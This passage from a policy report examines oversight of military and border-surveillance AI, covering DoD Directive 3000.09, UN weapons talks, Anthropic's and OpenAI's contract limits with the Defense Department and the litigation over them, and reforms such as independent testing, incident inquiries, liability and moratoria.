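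The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many weapons that can select and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover an unarmed drone that finds targets for others to bomb. All the reviewers work for the department, and civilians harmed by a weapon can't ask them to reconsider its approval.

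International agreements add little oversight for now. Government experts have been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a report due at a review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a non-binding resolution in favour of further talks, and three voted against.

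At the 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on matters such as human responsibility and testing, but the United States and China did not. The principles are voluntary and give no outside inspector access to a system. The UN talks concentrate on weapons, so a treaty could ban machines from firing by themselves without affecting software that picks targets for soldiers.

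### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Some AI companies have tried to set limits themselves. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) banned the use of its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute.

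In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law doesn't address how AI changes what surveillance can do, and that Claude couldn't yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

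In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. That label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

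On August 27 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government argued that the ruling did not settle a second designation, which it had already made under a different statute (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation. The majority's view was that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). One of the three judges dissented. Anthropic asked the court for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

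The district court found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the government accepted Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. But at the appeals court's hearing in May, two judges suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier were enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

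Neither ruling decided whether the Defense Department may use AI for mass surveillance. Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the district court also left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

Anthropic's limits were much weaker than the dispute over them suggests, because they existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. The version for national security users gave each prompt a risk score, but the scoring tool couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores, so the company might never have found out if an analyst had broken the terms.

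### OpenAI's terms, and whether contracts can replace law

OpenAI made its own agreement with the department at the end of February 2026. According to the company's published account, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes but may not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of US persons. After criticism, the two sides added that such surveillance includes tracking people with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters and keep staff with security clearances involved. These measures could let it notice some misuse that Anthropic would have missed. The word "intentionally" weakens this restriction, because a system that searches for foreigners may also surveil many Americans without anyone intending it.

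Both companies drew their limits on surveillance around Americans. If the woman in the desert valley is a migrant, neither contract's limit protects her.

The government has a strong argument against leaving such decisions to suppliers. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't have a supplier deciding in the middle of a war which operations to support. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The government's argument is a reason for legislators to set limits, but in January 2026 Hegseth instead ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every contract under which the department buys AI services. That clause makes the law the only limit, so the department may use AI in ways the law doesn't yet address.

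Contracts can be a useful check because a supplier knows its product's weaknesses and can act years before a legislature does. It can refuse to sell software for a task the software does badly, and the refusal is itself useful information. But the buyer can find a less demanding supplier, as the Defense Department did, and the company can drop its limits when it needs the money. The people under surveillance aren't parties to the contract, usually can't read it and generally can't enforce it.

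Congress could at least protect a supplier's freedom to refuse. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, a 2026 account of the July hearing, reports that a defence bill would stop the department from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would not help the people affected when a company accepts those terms.

Contracts are more useful when the law requires the buyer to include safeguards. Vought recommends terms that stop suppliers from using government data to improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission. Such a term would address EFF's complaint that the towers' images are used to improve Anduril's product, unless CBP gave permission.

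### Which reforms would add most

Five proposals recur in this debate. They do very different things:

| Proposal | Access to evidence | Power to compel change | Independence | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory impact assessment | Good on plans, poor on later use | Strong only if the system can't start without it | Weak if the agency assesses itself | The agency, when it buys a system |
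| Independent testing before purchase | Very good on accuracy | Strong, because a failed test can stop the sale | Good if the supplier doesn't choose the tester | The agency, when it buys a system |
| Incident inquiry | Very good if it can preserve records | Usually limited to recommendations | Good if a separate body runs it | A family, medical examiner or court |
| Liability | Good once a court orders disclosure | Strong, through compensation | Very good | The injured person |
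| Moratorium | None | Very strong while it lasts | Depends on who decides to end it | A legislature, court or regulator |

For border towers, independent testing should come first. CBP plans to buy 1,497 more towers, and one set of test walks could reveal a fault shared by hundreds of them. In his memo, Vought already tells agencies without access to a system's code to query the system and observe the results, or to give the supplier test data and obtain the output. Querying the system is better, because a supplier that runs the test can tune the software to the data.

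Testing can't show what officers will do with an alert. According to GAO, Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that some police officers cited frequent gunshot-sensor alerts in an area as part of their grounds for stopping people there. Officers could do the same even if the sensors were perfectly accurate.

Testing also cannot help when people fail to act on a correct detection. More than 600 people died in June 2023 when a boat sank off Pylos in Greece. Fill writes that it has become increasingly clear that aerial patrols had detected the vessel long before it sank. Greece's Ombudsman investigated after the coastguard declined to open its own disciplinary inquiry, and in 2025 recommended proceedings against eight senior officers. Deaths near surveillance towers need the same kind of inquiry, by a body that can order the footage preserved on the first day.

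Liability would make an agency pay for errors it can now ignore. If the agency at the hypothetical airport in the discussion of thresholds had to pay $500 to every traveller it wrongly flagged, moving from the low threshold to the high one would save it $2.25 million. It would wrongly flag 4,500 fewer people but miss 30 more targets. To justify keeping the low threshold, the agency would have to believe that finding each of those targets was worth at least $75,000.

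If an agency had to pay compensation only for wrongful stops, though, it could save money by detecting fewer people, which would endanger anyone lost in a desert. Families would also need a right to compensation for missed detections. Liability also depends on notice, since people can't sue over an alert they don't know about. Mackler proposes telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them and letting them challenge it.

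A moratorium is best for uses where an error does grave harm and nobody can yet correct it, such as detaining people based on a face match before they can contest it. Switching off every border tower would be harder to defend, because some have helped agents find people in danger. Pausing new towers until the first independent test is complete would keep that benefit and give CBP a reason to finish the test.

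### Cost, delay and security

Agencies object that more reviews would duplicate the ones they already do. ICE and the Secret Service told GAO that their privacy assessments were sufficient. The Secret Service added that companies running technology on its behalf were responsible for following the privacy principles. GAO replied that agencies remain responsible for how their own employees use the technology. Its auditors had also found gaps in the policies the Secret Service was defending.

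Inquiries would cost little compared with the programme's funding. The journalists counted about 95 deaths a year within range of border towers. At a hypothetical $20,000 each, inquiries into all of them would cost $1.9 million a year, while the programme is expected to receive roughly $1 billion from a single budget law.

A better objection is that testing causes delay. In his memo, Vought tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", and a good tower that arrives six months late may be too late to help someone. Agencies could address this by granting temporary approvals that expire on a fixed date unless the system passes its test. CBP's plan runs until 2034, so three months of trials for each model would hardly slow it down. A military commander facing an attack next week has a much stronger case for skipping a test, but the exception should end when the emergency does.

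Security is a good reason to limit who checks these systems, but not to rule out outside checks, because governments already trust private companies with secret work. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. An auditor's engineers can get clearance to test a system the same way a supplier's engineers do to build one. But vetting that takes 18 months has to start long before the auditors are needed for an inquiry.
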